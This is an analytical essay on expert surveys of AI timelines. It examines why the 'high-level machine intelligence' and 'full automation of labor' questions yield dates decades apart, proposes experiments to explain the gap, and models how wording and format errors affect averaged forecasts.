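Sampling noise may explain part of this. The first two waves were much smaller than the third, and the FAOL date is especially sensitive to small changes in the answers. In 2016 the combined FAOL forecast rose from 10% to 50% over a century, while the HLMI forecast did so over 36 years. If both rises were linear, a change of four percentage points in the average answer would move the FAOL date by about ten years and the HLMI date by less than four.

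The 10% dates for HLMI and FAOL also moved more consistently than the 50% dates. Both 10% dates moved later from 2016 to 2022, by 4 years for HLMI and 14 for FAOL, then earlier from 2022 to 2023, by 2 and 13 years. Of the 18 narrower tasks that the team could compare with 2016, 15 had also moved later. The HLMI median, which most people quote, is the exception to this pattern. So the direction of the changes does seem interpretable if you look at more than the headline dates.

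It is unclear whether changes in forecasts tell us about AI. Metaculus, a forecasting site, has a question about general AI whose terms stay fixed, so its wording can't explain changes in the forecast. Alexander describes how the forecast fell from 2055 to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3, then rose by about 15 years for "approximately no reason." It dropped again around the time Google described its PaLM language model in April 2022, though by his account PaLM mostly confirmed what people already expected. The forecasters were reacting, and sometimes overreacting, to news.

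The 2023 respondents had also just seen the launch of ChatGPT, two widely signed open letters about AI safety and the first serious moves toward regulation. Their earlier dates are good evidence that the year's events surprised them. That is some reason to think the 2022 dates were too late, but it doesn't show by how much. Agreement with other kinds of forecast adds less evidence than it might seem to, because those forecasters read the same news.

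### Someone has to guess

The last argument is that the survey is often better than what people would use in its place. In her FAQ for AI Impacts, Grace argues that policy already depends on guesses about the future. A government deciding whether to speed up a technology or regulate it carefully is guessing how large the benefits and harms will be. She would prefer trustworthy quantitative models where they exist, but argues that without them, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than "the unacknowledged guesses of whoever is called upon to make implicit bets."

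Forecasting models don't yet offer an easy alternative to surveys. Grace and colleagues list several that earlier reviewers had compared, with median dates from 2052, for a model based on the computing power of brains, to beyond the year 3000, for one based on how many insights the field still needs. That range of more than 900 years is much wider than the 69-year gap between the survey's dates.

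Alexander asks whether he could have replaced his whole article with the words "we don't know" in very large letters, and tentatively says no. His reasons are that:

1. Forecasts of this kind have done better than chance. Even in the 2022 survey, which he thinks went badly, the order in which respondents expected AI to master tasks had a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 with the order in which it did.
2. Doing better than zero information is easy. Most people think AI that beats humans at everything is more likely to arrive 20 years from now than 20 seconds from now, and more likely in 20 years than in 20 millennia. That is already a forecast.
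3. People use "we don't know" to cheat. They go from "it isn't definitely soon" to "it must be late," or the reverse, without noticing.

The correlation is weak support, because with only 32 milestones, chance alone would often produce one that large. The comparison with 20 millennia is sound, but you don't need to survey thousands of researchers to reach that conclusion. His worry about cheating is the most persuasive point, because it applies even if you think the survey is poor. Dismissing a forecast as too early or too late means trusting your own quick guess about everyone else's bias.

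However, the contradiction gives people a new way to cheat, because they can pick the question whose date they prefer. Alexander concluded in 2023 that we should expect, in 10 to 40 years, AI that can do anything humans can, and said the forecasts he had reviewed all agreed on this, "except arguably the second framing of Katja's survey." That exception is the FAOL question. His range fits the survey only if you ignore that question, and someone who wanted a late date could just as easily ignore the other one. The survey gives no basis for choosing between the two dates, so choosing one involves the same unacknowledged guess that Grace warns about.

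Someone who reports both dates and gives a reason for preferring one can still make this argument. But "better than an unacknowledged guess" is a much more accurate description of the whole set of answers than of 2047 alone.

### Has Grace changed her mind?

In 2018, Grace said that researchers' direct timeline estimates were probably "pretty uninformative", which sounds much harsher than her 2025 defense of the survey. In between, she told Filan that she would make the inconsistency "much more" of a headline finding. She also pointed out that, of the main wordings the team tried, people usually quote the one that produces the earliest dates.

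She still holds most of this view. The 2025 FAQ for AI Impacts lists "inconsistent and unreliable" predictions first among the survey's weaknesses. It also advises readers to treat the numbers as rough estimates, and says it is often better to respond with urgent, more careful analysis than to act on the exact figures. In 2018 she accepted that direct estimates were a small amount of evidence, and the 2025 advice does not depend on their being much more than that.

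Grace comes closest to reversing herself in the journal paper, which calls AI researchers "among the best-positioned to make informative educated guesses." "Informative" is hard to reconcile with "pretty uninformative," but she wrote that sentence with eight co-authors, and it follows several paragraphs about how badly experts forecast. The wording differs mostly because she was answering a different question. In 2018 an interviewer wanted to know how much to rely on the dates, and in 2025 she was responding to critics who thought the survey wasn't worth reading.

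### When AI will arrive and what researchers think

Grace has also always wanted the survey for something other than dates. She told Filan that one purpose was to create common knowledge, so that researchers would learn what their colleagues believed and people could cite thousands of them instead of a blog post listing a few. Her FAQ gives an example of why this matters. People had often claimed that nobody working in AI worries about it causing human extinction. That would have been a strong reason for the public to relax, but the survey showed that the claim was false.

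The contradiction weakens the survey more as evidence of when AI will arrive than as evidence of what researchers think. We can learn about the future of AI from a survey only through researchers' opinions, so anything that makes those opinions harder to measure also makes the dates less reliable as forecasts. The forecasts also depend on those opinions being correct. At most one of two incompatible dates can be right, even if both accurately record how researchers answered.

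The reversal mainly changes what we can conclude from the survey about researchers' opinions. They give even odds of human-level AI by 2047 when asked about tasks and by 2116 when asked about occupations, and many have no settled view. That describes what they think better than "Researchers expect human-level AI in 2047" does, and it is useful to know because governments consult them.

Opinions about risk varied less with the question's wording. According to AI Impacts, four versions of the question about extinction or similarly bad outcomes produced medians of 5% or 10% in 2023. The median was also 5% among people who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so a committed minority can't have produced that result.

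But these versions were much more alike than the HLMI and FAOL questions are. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study of the general public in which estimates of existential risk from AI fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when respondents first saw the odds of other rare events and answered in the form "1 in X." Grace replies that, as far as she knows, researchers have seen this effect only once, and that AI researchers who had thought more about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. Nobody has tried that format on the survey's own respondents.

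## The case that respondents answered two different questions

The two dates conflict only if respondents read both questions the way the survey team meant them. If they took "all occupations" to describe a harder milestone than "every task", then 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations could both be coherent forecasts. Critics and defenders of the surveys mostly agree, however, that respondents contradicted themselves, and argue about how much it matters.

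The survey team has never settled on an explanation. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues suggested that respondents might have counted physical work only when asked about occupations, or read FAOL as requiring adoption. In the journal version, they dropped both ideas and named only two specific differences, the "no disruption" condition on HLMI and the list of occupations that came before the FAOL question. Jeffrey Heninger, who worked at AI Impacts during the 2022 and 2023 surveys but wasn't deeply involved in them, reviewed the possible explanations in *'High-Level Machine Intelligence' and 'Full Automation of Labor' in the AI Impacts Surveys* (February 2025) and found none completely satisfactory.

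The FAOL group first dated four occupations, and those dates help test any explanation. In 2016 the dates for truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons (2053, according to Wiblin and Harris) were all earlier than the date for HLMI, while the date for AI researchers was decades later. A good explanation should therefore account for the long delay for AI researchers without predicting one for truck drivers.

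### "Task" as a short piece of work

Heninger's best guess is that the gap has something to do with what people imagine a task to be. Perhaps they hear "task" and think of sorting a list or answering a customer's question. Grace guessed in her 2018 interview with Wiblin and Harris that the HLMI group was mostly thinking of things "you can do in five minutes," whereas a surgeon's job includes work that goes on for many hours. Heninger adds that jobs include responsibilities too broad or vague to be called tasks. If so, a machine could do every task it was given and still be unable to do a whole job.

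This fits the four occupations fairly well, since driving a truck is mostly one continuous activity and AI research isn't. The survey's narrower questions also support this explanation. Grace and colleagues report that respondents in 2023 expected that in 19 years AI would be able to take a one-sentence research question in machine learning, run the study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. Writing such papers is much of what an AI researcher does, but respondents still expected the occupation to be automated later than HLMI, which was 24 years away. The comparison is a little unfair because a task counted as feasible once a well-funded lab could, within a year, build a system to do it, even if the system cost more than a person.

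Before the 2016 survey, one AI researcher told the team to ask about occupations because he thought the answers would be very different. He thought people took "human level" to mean a person without special skills, so they could expect human-level AI in 20 years and automated AI research in 60. Grace recalled that the team had meant the best human performance and had tried to make this clear. But the HLMI definition in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* compares machines only with "human workers," which could still mean ordinary workers. The occupation question is much harder to read that way, because the workers who do surgery, for example, are surgeons.

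Grace said that when people see the two questions side by side, they often agree that automating all occupations is part of automating all tasks. This is a problem for the explanation that respondents answered two different questions. People may read "tasks" more narrowly when they see one question alone, but they don't seem to hold that reading on reflection.

The other problem is a question that the survey's critics and defenders have largely overlooked. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some participants had to assume that HLMI existed and estimate the chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within thirty years. Their median answer was 60%. That is a higher bar than FAOL, which requires machines only to be better and cheaper, so anyone who believed that occupations would be automated seven decades after tasks should have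 answered well below 50%. The same participants gave a median of 10% for two years, which allows for a real delay between the milestones. But a delay consistent with these answers seems unlikely to be much longer than thirty years, which leaves more than half of the gap unexplained.

### Physical work counted only under occupations

HLMI stands for "high-level machine intelligence," and someone could easily take the word "intelligence" to mean that the question is only about mental work, even though jobs like nursing and plumbing also involve physical work. Grace and colleagues thought this reading was possible because of what they saw when they tested questions on researchers.

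If robotics were the obstacle, the jobs that need the most handwork should come last. The answers go the other way. In 2016 respondents expected machines to replace surgeons several decades before they replaced AI researchers, who could do most of their work with a keyboard. In 2023 the FAOL group also named occupations that they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and the most common categories were:

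| Category of occupation | Answers |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 91 |
| Life, physical and social science | 77 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 56 |
| Management | 49 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 |

Only healthcare depends heavily on manual skill. Computer scientists may have put their own field first because they know its difficulties best, or because they like to think it's hard.

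Respondents weren't especially pessimistic about robots either. They expected machines to be able to fold laundry and assemble LEGO sets within ten years, and to wire a new house in 17. Heninger points out that, on the physical reading, researchers would have to believe that robotics would need another fifty years or more to match the human hand, even with help from machines that already beat people at every mental task. Some respondents may believe that, but little suggests that most do.

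### Adoption

"Full automation of labor" sounds like an economy in which nobody works. A respondent who pictured that would add to their forecast the time employers need to buy machines, regulators to allow them and customers to accept them.

The instruction to think about feasibility counts against this reading. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) shows that the FAOL group saw it twice before giving a date for FAOL, while the HLMI group saw it only once. However, the final FAOL question did not repeat the instruction, and its wording may have weakened the instruction's effect. In the fixed-years format, people gave the chance that HLMI "exists" by a certain year, but the chance that full automation of labor "will happen." A machine can exist without leaving the laboratory, whereas saying that automation "will happen" suggests a change in workplaces. Even specialists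 can make this mistake, as the 2026 forecasting review did when it described FAOL as requiring deployment.

The mistake would have to be very large to produce the gap, though. On this reading, respondents expected employers to keep hiring people for several decades after machines could do every job better and more cheaply. Heninger finds this an interesting claim about society but doesn't know whether many respondents had it in mind. The truck-driver date is a bigger difficulty, because replacing millions of drivers would take years of lawmaking and investment, and respondents still said 2027. They might have thought about feasibility for each occupation and switched to adoption for the last question, but that wouldn't explain why their date for AI researchers was already so late.

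### The condition attached only to HLMI

Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. A forecast made under that assumption can, without contradiction, be much earlier than one that allows for a world war.

This is the one explanation whose size we can work out. Let N mean that no major disruption occurs before year t. FAOL can arrive by t with or without a disruption, so its probability is at least the probability that it arrives without one. If HLMI implies FAOL, then

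P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(N) × P(HLMI by t, given N).

In the 2023 fixed-years answers, the mean probabilities within ten years were 6.0% for FAOL and 18.3% for HLMI. If we treat these averages as one person's beliefs, which is rough but good enough here, then

P(N) ≤ 6.0 / 18.3 ≈ 33%.

So our average respondent would have to believe there is at least a two-in-three chance that a disaster will seriously set back science within ten years. The figures for 20 years imply at least a 65% chance.

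Hardly anyone expects a collapse that would delay AI by decades. Heninger considers catastrophic climate change, nuclear war and a pandemic much worse than COVID, and judges none of them likely enough on these timescales. COVID itself didn't delay AI by decades. He also mentions that AI too weak to count as HLMI could cause a collapse, or that campaigners could succeed in pausing AI research. But the campaign group he has in mind didn't exist in 2016, when the gap was already 75 years. A collapse would presumably have delayed self-driving trucks as well. And most respondents would have had to notice that the condition was missing from their question without having seen the version that included it. The condition may account for a few years of the gap.

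### The list of occupations

Dating specific occupations first could have affected the FAOL group's final answer in two ways.

One explanation is that each answer pushes the next one later. Suppose a respondent has just written that AI researchers will become automatable in 60 years. They then have to name an occupation that will be among the last, so they pick something harder and write 80. Next they have to date the automation of all occupations. To be consistent, they can't answer below 80, and 100 feels about right because "all" sounds harder than any single case. Someone in the HLMI group with the same opinions has no earlier answers to stay consistent with and writes 25.

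The ratchet, in which each harder job pushes the next date later, is weaker than some readers have assumed. In both the 2016 and 2022 questionnaires, AI Impacts printed the jobs in the order truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher, not in order of increasing difficulty as the commenter under Yudkowsky's essay pictured. Respondents gave 2053 for surgeons and then an earlier date, 2031, for retail salespeople. The upward pressure begins only when respondents name one of the last occupations, after much of the gap between HLMI and FAOL has already appeared. In the North American group's 2016 answers, the date for AI researchers already accounted for 50 of the 95 years between the two. In the Asian group it accounted for the whole gap, so the later steps added nothing.

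The other possibility is "unpacking," an effect described by support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994. According to the theory, people judge descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of A rather than its alternative B is

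P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

If someone divides B into separate possibilities B₁ and B₂ and names them, their support usually adds up to more than B had as a whole:

s(B) ≤ s(B₁) + s(B₂).

Naming specific possibilities reminds people of reasons they had overlooked and makes those possibilities seem more vivid. Here A is "machines can do every job by 2070" and B is "there is still some job they can't do." Suppose, with invented numbers, that A and B each have a support of 1, so the respondent says 50%. Then the survey brings up surgeons, AI researchers and a third occupation that the respondent chose for its difficulty. If these possibilities and "some other job" now have a combined support of 3, the answer falls to 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%, even though the respondent has learned nothing new about AI.

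Unpacking fits the answers about the four occupations better than the ratchet does, because it can also work within a single job. AI researchers who read "AI researcher" think of choosing problems, distrusting results that look too good and persuading colleagues, whereas "every task" brings nothing in particular to mind. The respondents could presumably unpack their own occupation more easily than truck driving. Grace made a similar point in 2018 when she said that the occupation questions made people think about concrete things in much more detail.

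Heninger suggests that examples might have influenced the HLMI group too. Respondents rated four narrower tasks, most of which looked fairly easy, and may have taken "every task" to mean every task of that sort. But in the 2016 and 2022 questionnaires, the HLMI question was in the first of seven parts and the narrower tasks were in the fifth. The examples therefore came too late to affect the HLMI answers in those years, including 2022, when the gap was largest. AI Impacts changed the order of the questions in 2023, so his suggestion may still apply to that year.

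The ratchet and unpacking explain why the answers conflict, but they don't make the answers consistent. A respondent under either influence could understand both milestones exactly as the survey team intended and still give incompatible probabilities. If the list caused most of the conflict, respondents gave two different answers to the same question, and the critics and defenders were right to argue about how much that matters.

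### An occupation question with an early answer

In 2026 another group of experts dated a milestone defined by occupations and gave an answer close to the HLMI date. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports results from a wave of the LEAP survey held between April 20 and May 11. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

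The condition matters because the median expert gave only an 80% chance that it would happen before 2100. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, in the late 2050s if we draw a straight line between the published points. This is about ten years after the 2023 survey's date for HLMI and almost sixty years before its date for FAOL.

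So experts don't automatically think of the next century when they read the word "occupation." But the LEAP question differs from FAOL in nearly everything else:

| | FAOL, 2023 | LEAP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 774 authors at leading AI venues | A chosen panel that includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers |
| Work covered | All occupations | Primarily non-physical occupations |
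| Performance | Better than human workers | Better than the 90th-percentile professional of 2025, on at least 90% of economically useful non-physical tasks |
| Cost | Cheaper than human workers | Up to five times the cost of human labor |
| Availability | Feasible | Commercially available |
| What counts as arrival | Machines could do the work | More than half of the panel agrees that AGI exists |
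| Condition on the date | None | Arrival before 2100 |

Some of these differences make the LEAP milestone easier to reach and some make it harder. The 90% threshold probably lowers the bar the most, because the remaining tenth of a job could contain the judgment and coordination that people leave out when they think of tasks. A footnote in the institute's post defines the milestone differently again, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The reference to the panel's agreement complicates the milestone further, because *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* had already shown how easily readers confuse a forecast of a panel's opinion with a forecast of AI.

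The panel may also have been more optimistic, or have seen more progress. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The 2023 ESPAI respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would solve such a problem without human help by 2050. The tests aren't the same, but the difference suggests that the LEAP experts might have given an earlier date for FAOL as well.

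The LEAP result counts most against the idea that automating occupations, as such, seems a lifetime away to respondents. It doesn't show which of the other explanations is right, because the institute's definition excludes physical jobs and describes each occupation through the tasks people in it perform. Either change could have produced the earlier date, as could the absence of a list like the one in ESPAI.

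### What the explanations do to each date

If we knew which explanation was right, we would know which answer to discount, and they don't all point the same way.

| Explanation | The HLMI date | The FAOL date |
|---|---|---|
| "Task" means short, well-specified work | Too early for HLMI as defined, but informative about narrower systems | Closer to what the team wanted to ask |
| Physical work counted only under occupations | A forecast about mental work only | A forecast that includes robotics |
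| Adoption read into FAOL | Sound as a forecast of capability | Too late for capability, but informative about deployment |
| "No disruption" condition | Too early unless progress is smooth | Sound as an unconditional forecast |
| Ratchet | Unaffected | Too late |
| Unpacking | Possibly too early, because people forgot obstacles | Possibly better considered, or possibly too late because the obstacles became too vivid |

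Someone who prefers the HLMI date therefore needs the adoption reading or the ratchet to be right, and neither fits the date for AI researchers well. The narrow reading of "task" fits it better, and it supports the FAOL date. Unpacking also fits well, but it doesn't show which date to prefer, because support theory predicts only that added detail will change the answer, not that it will make the answer more accurate.

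Both wordings probably affected the answers, with "task" suggesting something small and the list then making the difficulties of whole occupations hard to ignore. If so, 2047 is too early for HLMI as defined, but 2116 is not necessarily right.

### An experiment that could separate them

AI Impacts could start with the comments it already has from respondents who were invited to say how they had interpreted the HLMI or FAOL questions. Those comments might show that people were worrying about robots or employers. Heninger suggests another easy check, which is whether respondents who got harder narrow tasks gave later dates for HLMI. Since the survey assigned those tasks at random, a difference would show that examples change what people take "every task" to mean. The check would work only for respondents who saw the tasks before the HLMI question.

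A new experiment would ask the same people both questions, as Heninger also proposes, and randomize which one they see first. The first answers would reproduce the existing comparison between groups. The second would show what people do once they can see the conflict, especially if they can go back and change their first answer. The researchers would also vary the following at random:

1. **The condition.** Half of the respondents assume no major disruption for both milestones, and half for neither. If the condition matters, the gap should shrink when both questions treat it the same way.
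2. **The list.** Some respondents date the occupations before FAOL, some date them before HLMI, and some never see them. If the list causes the delay, it should delay whichever milestone follows it.
3. **Reading or dating.** Some respondents only read the list and describe what makes each job difficult, without giving any dates. Unpacking should still push FAOL later, but the ratchet should disappear because there is no earlier number to exceed.
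4. **The definitions.** Some versions state that tasks can take years and include physical work. If people had been leaving these out, HLMI should move later while FAOL stays where it is.

The researchers could test whether respondents took full automation of labor (FAOL) to mean adoption by adding a separate question about when machines will actually do nearly all paid work. Respondents who had read FAOL that way would give roughly the same date, while the others would give a later one.

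None of this needs a huge sample. If 800 people answered and half of them got a changed version of the survey, the standard error for a difference in mean probability would be at most about 3.5 percentage points, compared with a gap of 30 points in the 2023 answers. Interviews with a few dozen respondents would help reveal the reasoning behind their answers. Someone who keeps the two dates 70 years apart after reading both definitions should be able to name a job that machines still couldn't do in 2080 and explain why it doesn't count as a task.

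## Whether framing errors cancel when answers are combined

Defenders of the surveys rely on averaging to cancel respondents' errors, and critics reply that averaging can't cancel an error in the question itself. Both are right about the arithmetic, and writing down the two kinds of error separately makes it clearer how much of the survey's error each side is talking about.

### Four terms

Suppose a respondent says a milestone is Y years away. It is easier to work with the natural logarithm of Y, because the answers bunch up at the near end and trail off into centuries, and because a ten-year mistake matters much more for something 20 years away than for something 100 years away. Then

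log Y = b + w + f + e.

Here b is the natural logarithm of the number of years that AI researchers as a group expect, if such a number exists. The wording of the question (tasks or occupations) adds the error w, the answer format (fixed years or fixed probabilities) adds the error f, and e is whatever is specific to the respondent. Adding logarithms multiplies the years, so a w of 0.69 doubles the answer.

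Now average the answers of N people, spread evenly over W wordings and F formats. If the errors are independent, the variance of the average is

σ_w²/W + σ_f²/F + σ_e²/N,

where each σ is the typical size of that error. Recruiting another thousand researchers increases N and leaves W and F where they were.

The personal errors are large, but averaging over many respondents reduces them. In the raw 2023 answers that Adamczewski gives for the fixed-probabilities format, the middle 70% of respondents expected HLMI to reach a 50% chance of arriving in 7 to 50 years, and FAOL in 20 to 200. Both ranges correspond to a σ_e of about 1, so a typical respondent differs from the group by a factor of nearly three. Dividing σ_e by the square root of the 2,488 usable answers to the two questions leaves an error of 0.02, or about 2%.

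Real forecasts do improve in this way. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, taking the median forecast in a large 2022 tournament improved accuracy over individual forecasters by about one standard deviation. But when the institute scored 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025, it found that superforecasters and subject experts had both underestimated AI progress, an error that combining their forecasts did not remove.

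Personal errors aren't fully independent either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists in the same tournament were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. ESPAI respondents educated in Asia and those educated in North America show a similar difference. Part of e is therefore shared within groups, and the average depends on how many people from each group reply.

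### Two wordings

In 2023 the HLMI question gave 24 years and the FAOL question 93. Their logarithms are 3.18 and 4.53, which average 3.86, or 47 years. This is the geometric mean of the two answers, and it points to 2070. (Adamczewski's published pooled estimate, which he reached by another route, is 2073.)

To put an error on the 47 years, treat the two wordings as random draws from all the reasonable ways of asking when machines will outdo people at everything. The standard deviation of two numbers is their difference divided by √2, and the standard error of their average divides by √2 again:

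σ_w = 1.35 / √2 = 0.96

standard error = 0.96 / √2 = 0.68

An error of 0.68 in the logarithm is a factor of about 2, so the range within one standard error of 47 years runs from 24 to 93 years. Averaging the two answers gives a midpoint, but the margin of error still spans the original disagreement, because the standard error of the mean of two numbers is always half the distance between them. Doubling the number of respondents would change the 0.68 only in the fourth decimal place.

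Even this range overstates the precision of the estimate. One standard error either way catches the right value about two times in three only if we know how much wordings vary. With just two independent draws, the range runs from one to the other, so it contains the median of their distribution only half the time. A 95% confidence interval, calculated with the standard formula for so small a sample, runs from about three days to about 260,000 years. That interval is not believable, but two wordings alone can't justify a narrower one at that confidence level.

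The average also depends on which questions are counted. The survey's third method of estimating a date, which extrapolates from progress in each respondent's own subfield, gave 19 years. Counting it as a third wording lowers the average from 47 years to 35, with a range of 21 to 57. It is arguably too different a question to count, but whoever combines the answers has to make that decision.

There is weak evidence that combining the wordings cancels some of the framing error. Between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI and FAOL forecasts moved in opposite directions, but their geometric mean was 73 years in both waves, then fell to 47 in 2023. We would expect roughly these numbers if researchers' overall view hardly changed in the first six years and then moved sharply after ChatGPT. The evidence is weak because only about 97 people gave FAOL dates in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so chance could easily have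 produced the match.

### Weighing the survey against a prior

The wording term matters most to someone who already has a view. The usual way to combine a prior estimate with new evidence is to weight each by its precision, which is one divided by its variance:

new log estimate = (p₁ × prior + p₂ × survey) / (p₁ + p₂).

Suppose that in 2023 a reader expected human-level AI in about 15 years, give or take a factor of two. That prior has a precision of about 2.1. How far the survey's 47 years should move the reader depends on which errors they allow for:

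| Errors the reader allows for | Survey's error, as a factor | Weight on the survey | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal only | 1.02 | 99.9% | 47 years |
| Personal and wording | 1.97 | 51% | 27 years |
| Personal, wording and format | 2.14 | 45% | 25 years |
| All of these, plus a factor of two that every wording shares | 2.80 | 31% | 21 years |

The prior and the shared error in the last row are invented for illustration, but the drop from the first row to the second doesn't depend much on the details. A reader who counts only sampling error has to abandon their own view almost completely. If they also count the error from question wording, they give the answers of thousands of researchers about as much weight as one rough guess.

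The last row is included because b is what researchers believe, and they may be wrong. Averaging even an unlimited number of wordings would only give b. Two wordings aren't enough to tell whether the errors center on the truth, because the gap between the two dates could be the same if both were too late or both too early.

### The format error has a direction

Treating framing errors as random is least convincing for the answer format, because the direction of its effect is known. Grace and colleagues found that the fixed-years format gave later dates in all three waves they report. In 2023 it put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 17 in the fixed-probabilities format. The 2047 date therefore combines answers of 2057 and 2040, even without including the occupation question.

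The answers about retail salespeople show how large the effect is. In Adamczewski's analysis, the median respondent in the fixed-years format gave a 50% chance that machines could do the job by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities format, about 85% of respondents put the 50% chance at 2043 or earlier.

Grace told Filan that the effect was consistent across the narrower tasks too, and that the team had tried both formats beforehand on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid jobs. She guessed that people like to give low probabilities, which makes the fixed-years answers late. She also guessed that people asked when the chance will reach 90% give early answers because naming a year like 3000 feels odd.

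If the two formats err in opposite directions, averaging their answers cancels some of the error. It would cancel all of it only if the two errors were equally large, and nobody has a reason to think they are.

Some evidence favors the fixed-probabilities format. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) had 1,147 people forecast quantities such as the dollar's exchange rate against the ruble. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first survey and in the fifth was 0.58 with fixed probabilities and 0.26 with fixed values, the counterpart of fixed years. That makes fixed probabilities better for identifying good forecasters. It doesn't show that the dates are right on average, since a format that halved everyone's answer could still rank people perfectly. Some participants also gave fixed-probabilities answers in an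 impossible order, which suggests that the format confused them.

Looking at more surveys doesn't solve the problem because, as Grace pointed out, surveys usually use the framing that gives the earliest dates. A reader who averages ten such surveys has ten samples of respondents but perhaps only one framing. Agreement among the surveys would be reassuring about e but would provide almost no evidence about w or f.

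Adamczewski makes a fair point against anyone who refuses to combine the tasks and occupations wordings. Grace and colleagues keep those wordings apart but merge the two question formats, and a consistent opponent of averaging would have to keep the formats apart too. The best reply is that the two formats share one definition and so certainly concern the same event, whereas people dispute whether the tasks and occupations wordings do.

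### Six orders of magnitude

Wording may be able to shift answers by more than the gap between HLMI and FAOL. The largest effect in this literature is on estimates of extinction risk, in a survey of the public that Ezra Karger and colleagues reported in 2023 with the tournament results that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* introduced. The median answer among 912 college graduates was a 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first read the odds of some other events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then filled in the X in "1-in-X." Their median was 1 in 30 million, lower by a factor of 600,000.

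The two answers are so far apart that the combined result depends on the type of average. Their arithmetic mean is about 1%, and their geometric mean is about 1 in 39,000.

In her FAQ for AI Impacts, Grace doubts that AI researchers who say 5% really mean something minuscule. Someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would presumably write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if those were all confused attempts at tiny numbers. She adds that even if the effect is real and widespread, the answers from the second prompt might not be the more reliable ones.

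That last argument seems the strongest. A list of lightning deaths and other rare events could lower answers, just as a percentage box raises them. But using this argument to defend the 5% means conceding that we don't know which prompt to trust, which is the critics' complaint. She also observes that researchers who had thought more about the subject gave similar or higher numbers. This is a weaker argument because, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix, people may think a lot about AI risk because it already worries them.

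Grace also calls the effect a single observation, which is strictly true. However, answers about extinction had been this unstable before. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes two surveys by Greenberg, each with more than 200 people on Mechanical Turk. The surveys used the same wording, but their medians were 1% and 0.00001%. A median can shift that much if the answers form two distant clumps of similar size, because a few extra answers in either clump can move the median there.

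This shows that σ_w can be far larger than a couple of similar wordings would suggest, but none of it transfers directly to dates. The estimated time until an even chance of HLMI can't plausibly change by a factor of 600,000, and AI researchers are more used to probabilities than the public is.

### The weakness of the occupation date

The 93 is the less reliable of the two numbers behind the 47 years. In the fixed-years format, the average chance of HLMI passed 50% within the period that respondents considered. The average chance of FAOL got only halfway to 50%, so any date that format gives for a 50% chance of FAOL is an extrapolation.

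A respondent who gave the median answers would give FAOL a 2% chance within 20 years and a 10% chance within 50. A gamma curve through those two points reaches 50% after about 160 years. A Weibull curve, another standard choice, reaches it after about 142 years, and a lognormal curve after about 229. All three match both answers exactly and give about half a percent at ten years, so we can't determine from the respondent's answers which curve to use.

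Adamczewski tried several families of curves and found that the choice hardly changed the aggregate. But all of these curves eventually rise to 100%. Someone who thinks there is a good chance that machines will never do every job can write "never" in the fixed-probabilities format. In the fixed-years format they can only give low probabilities, and fitting a curve to those answers produces a late date instead.

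The other weakness is that the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 cluster near zero and near one. Adamczewski found that a large majority gave FAOL very low probabilities for 2040 and 2060, while a few gave high ones. Most respondents were nearly certain that FAOL would have arrived by 2500, but a substantial minority doubted it. The HLMI answers never split so sharply.

The averaged FAOL curve is extremely flat. In Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, the curve reached 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 (the published date was 2116) and 80% in 2843. The HLMI curve reached the same levels in 2031, 2047 and 2110. Because the FAOL curve takes seven centuries to rise from 50% to 80%, a few more doubters in the sample can move its median by decades.

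This breaks the model, and adding respondents can't fix it. Canceling the personal term is useful if people scatter around a shared belief b, but they don't seem to have one on FAOL.

Some of the split may reflect the question format rather than disagreement between respondents. The aggregate combines both formats, and the fixed-years format pushes answers later, so people who got that format may be overrepresented in one cluster. Adamczewski concedes in a footnote that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of divided. His code and the survey data are public, so anyone could check by plotting the two formats separately.

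### Many wordings, assigned at random

To find out whether wording errors cancel, researchers would have to sample wordings the way they already sample people. They could ask a dozen or more writers, including some who expect AI soon and some who don't, to describe the same milestone in their own words. A separate group would remove any description that could come true without the others also coming true. Each respondent would then be randomly assigned one of the remaining wordings and one format.

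AI Impacts could use more wordings without recruiting more respondents. For a fixed number of respondents, each added wording reduces the error from wording without increasing the error from differences between people. With 20 wordings and the 2,488 answers from 2023, each wording would have about 124 respondents. If the wordings varied as much as HLMI and FAOL do, the error from wording would fall from a factor of 2 to a factor of 1.24, and a central estimate of 47 years would have a range of about 38 to 59 years.

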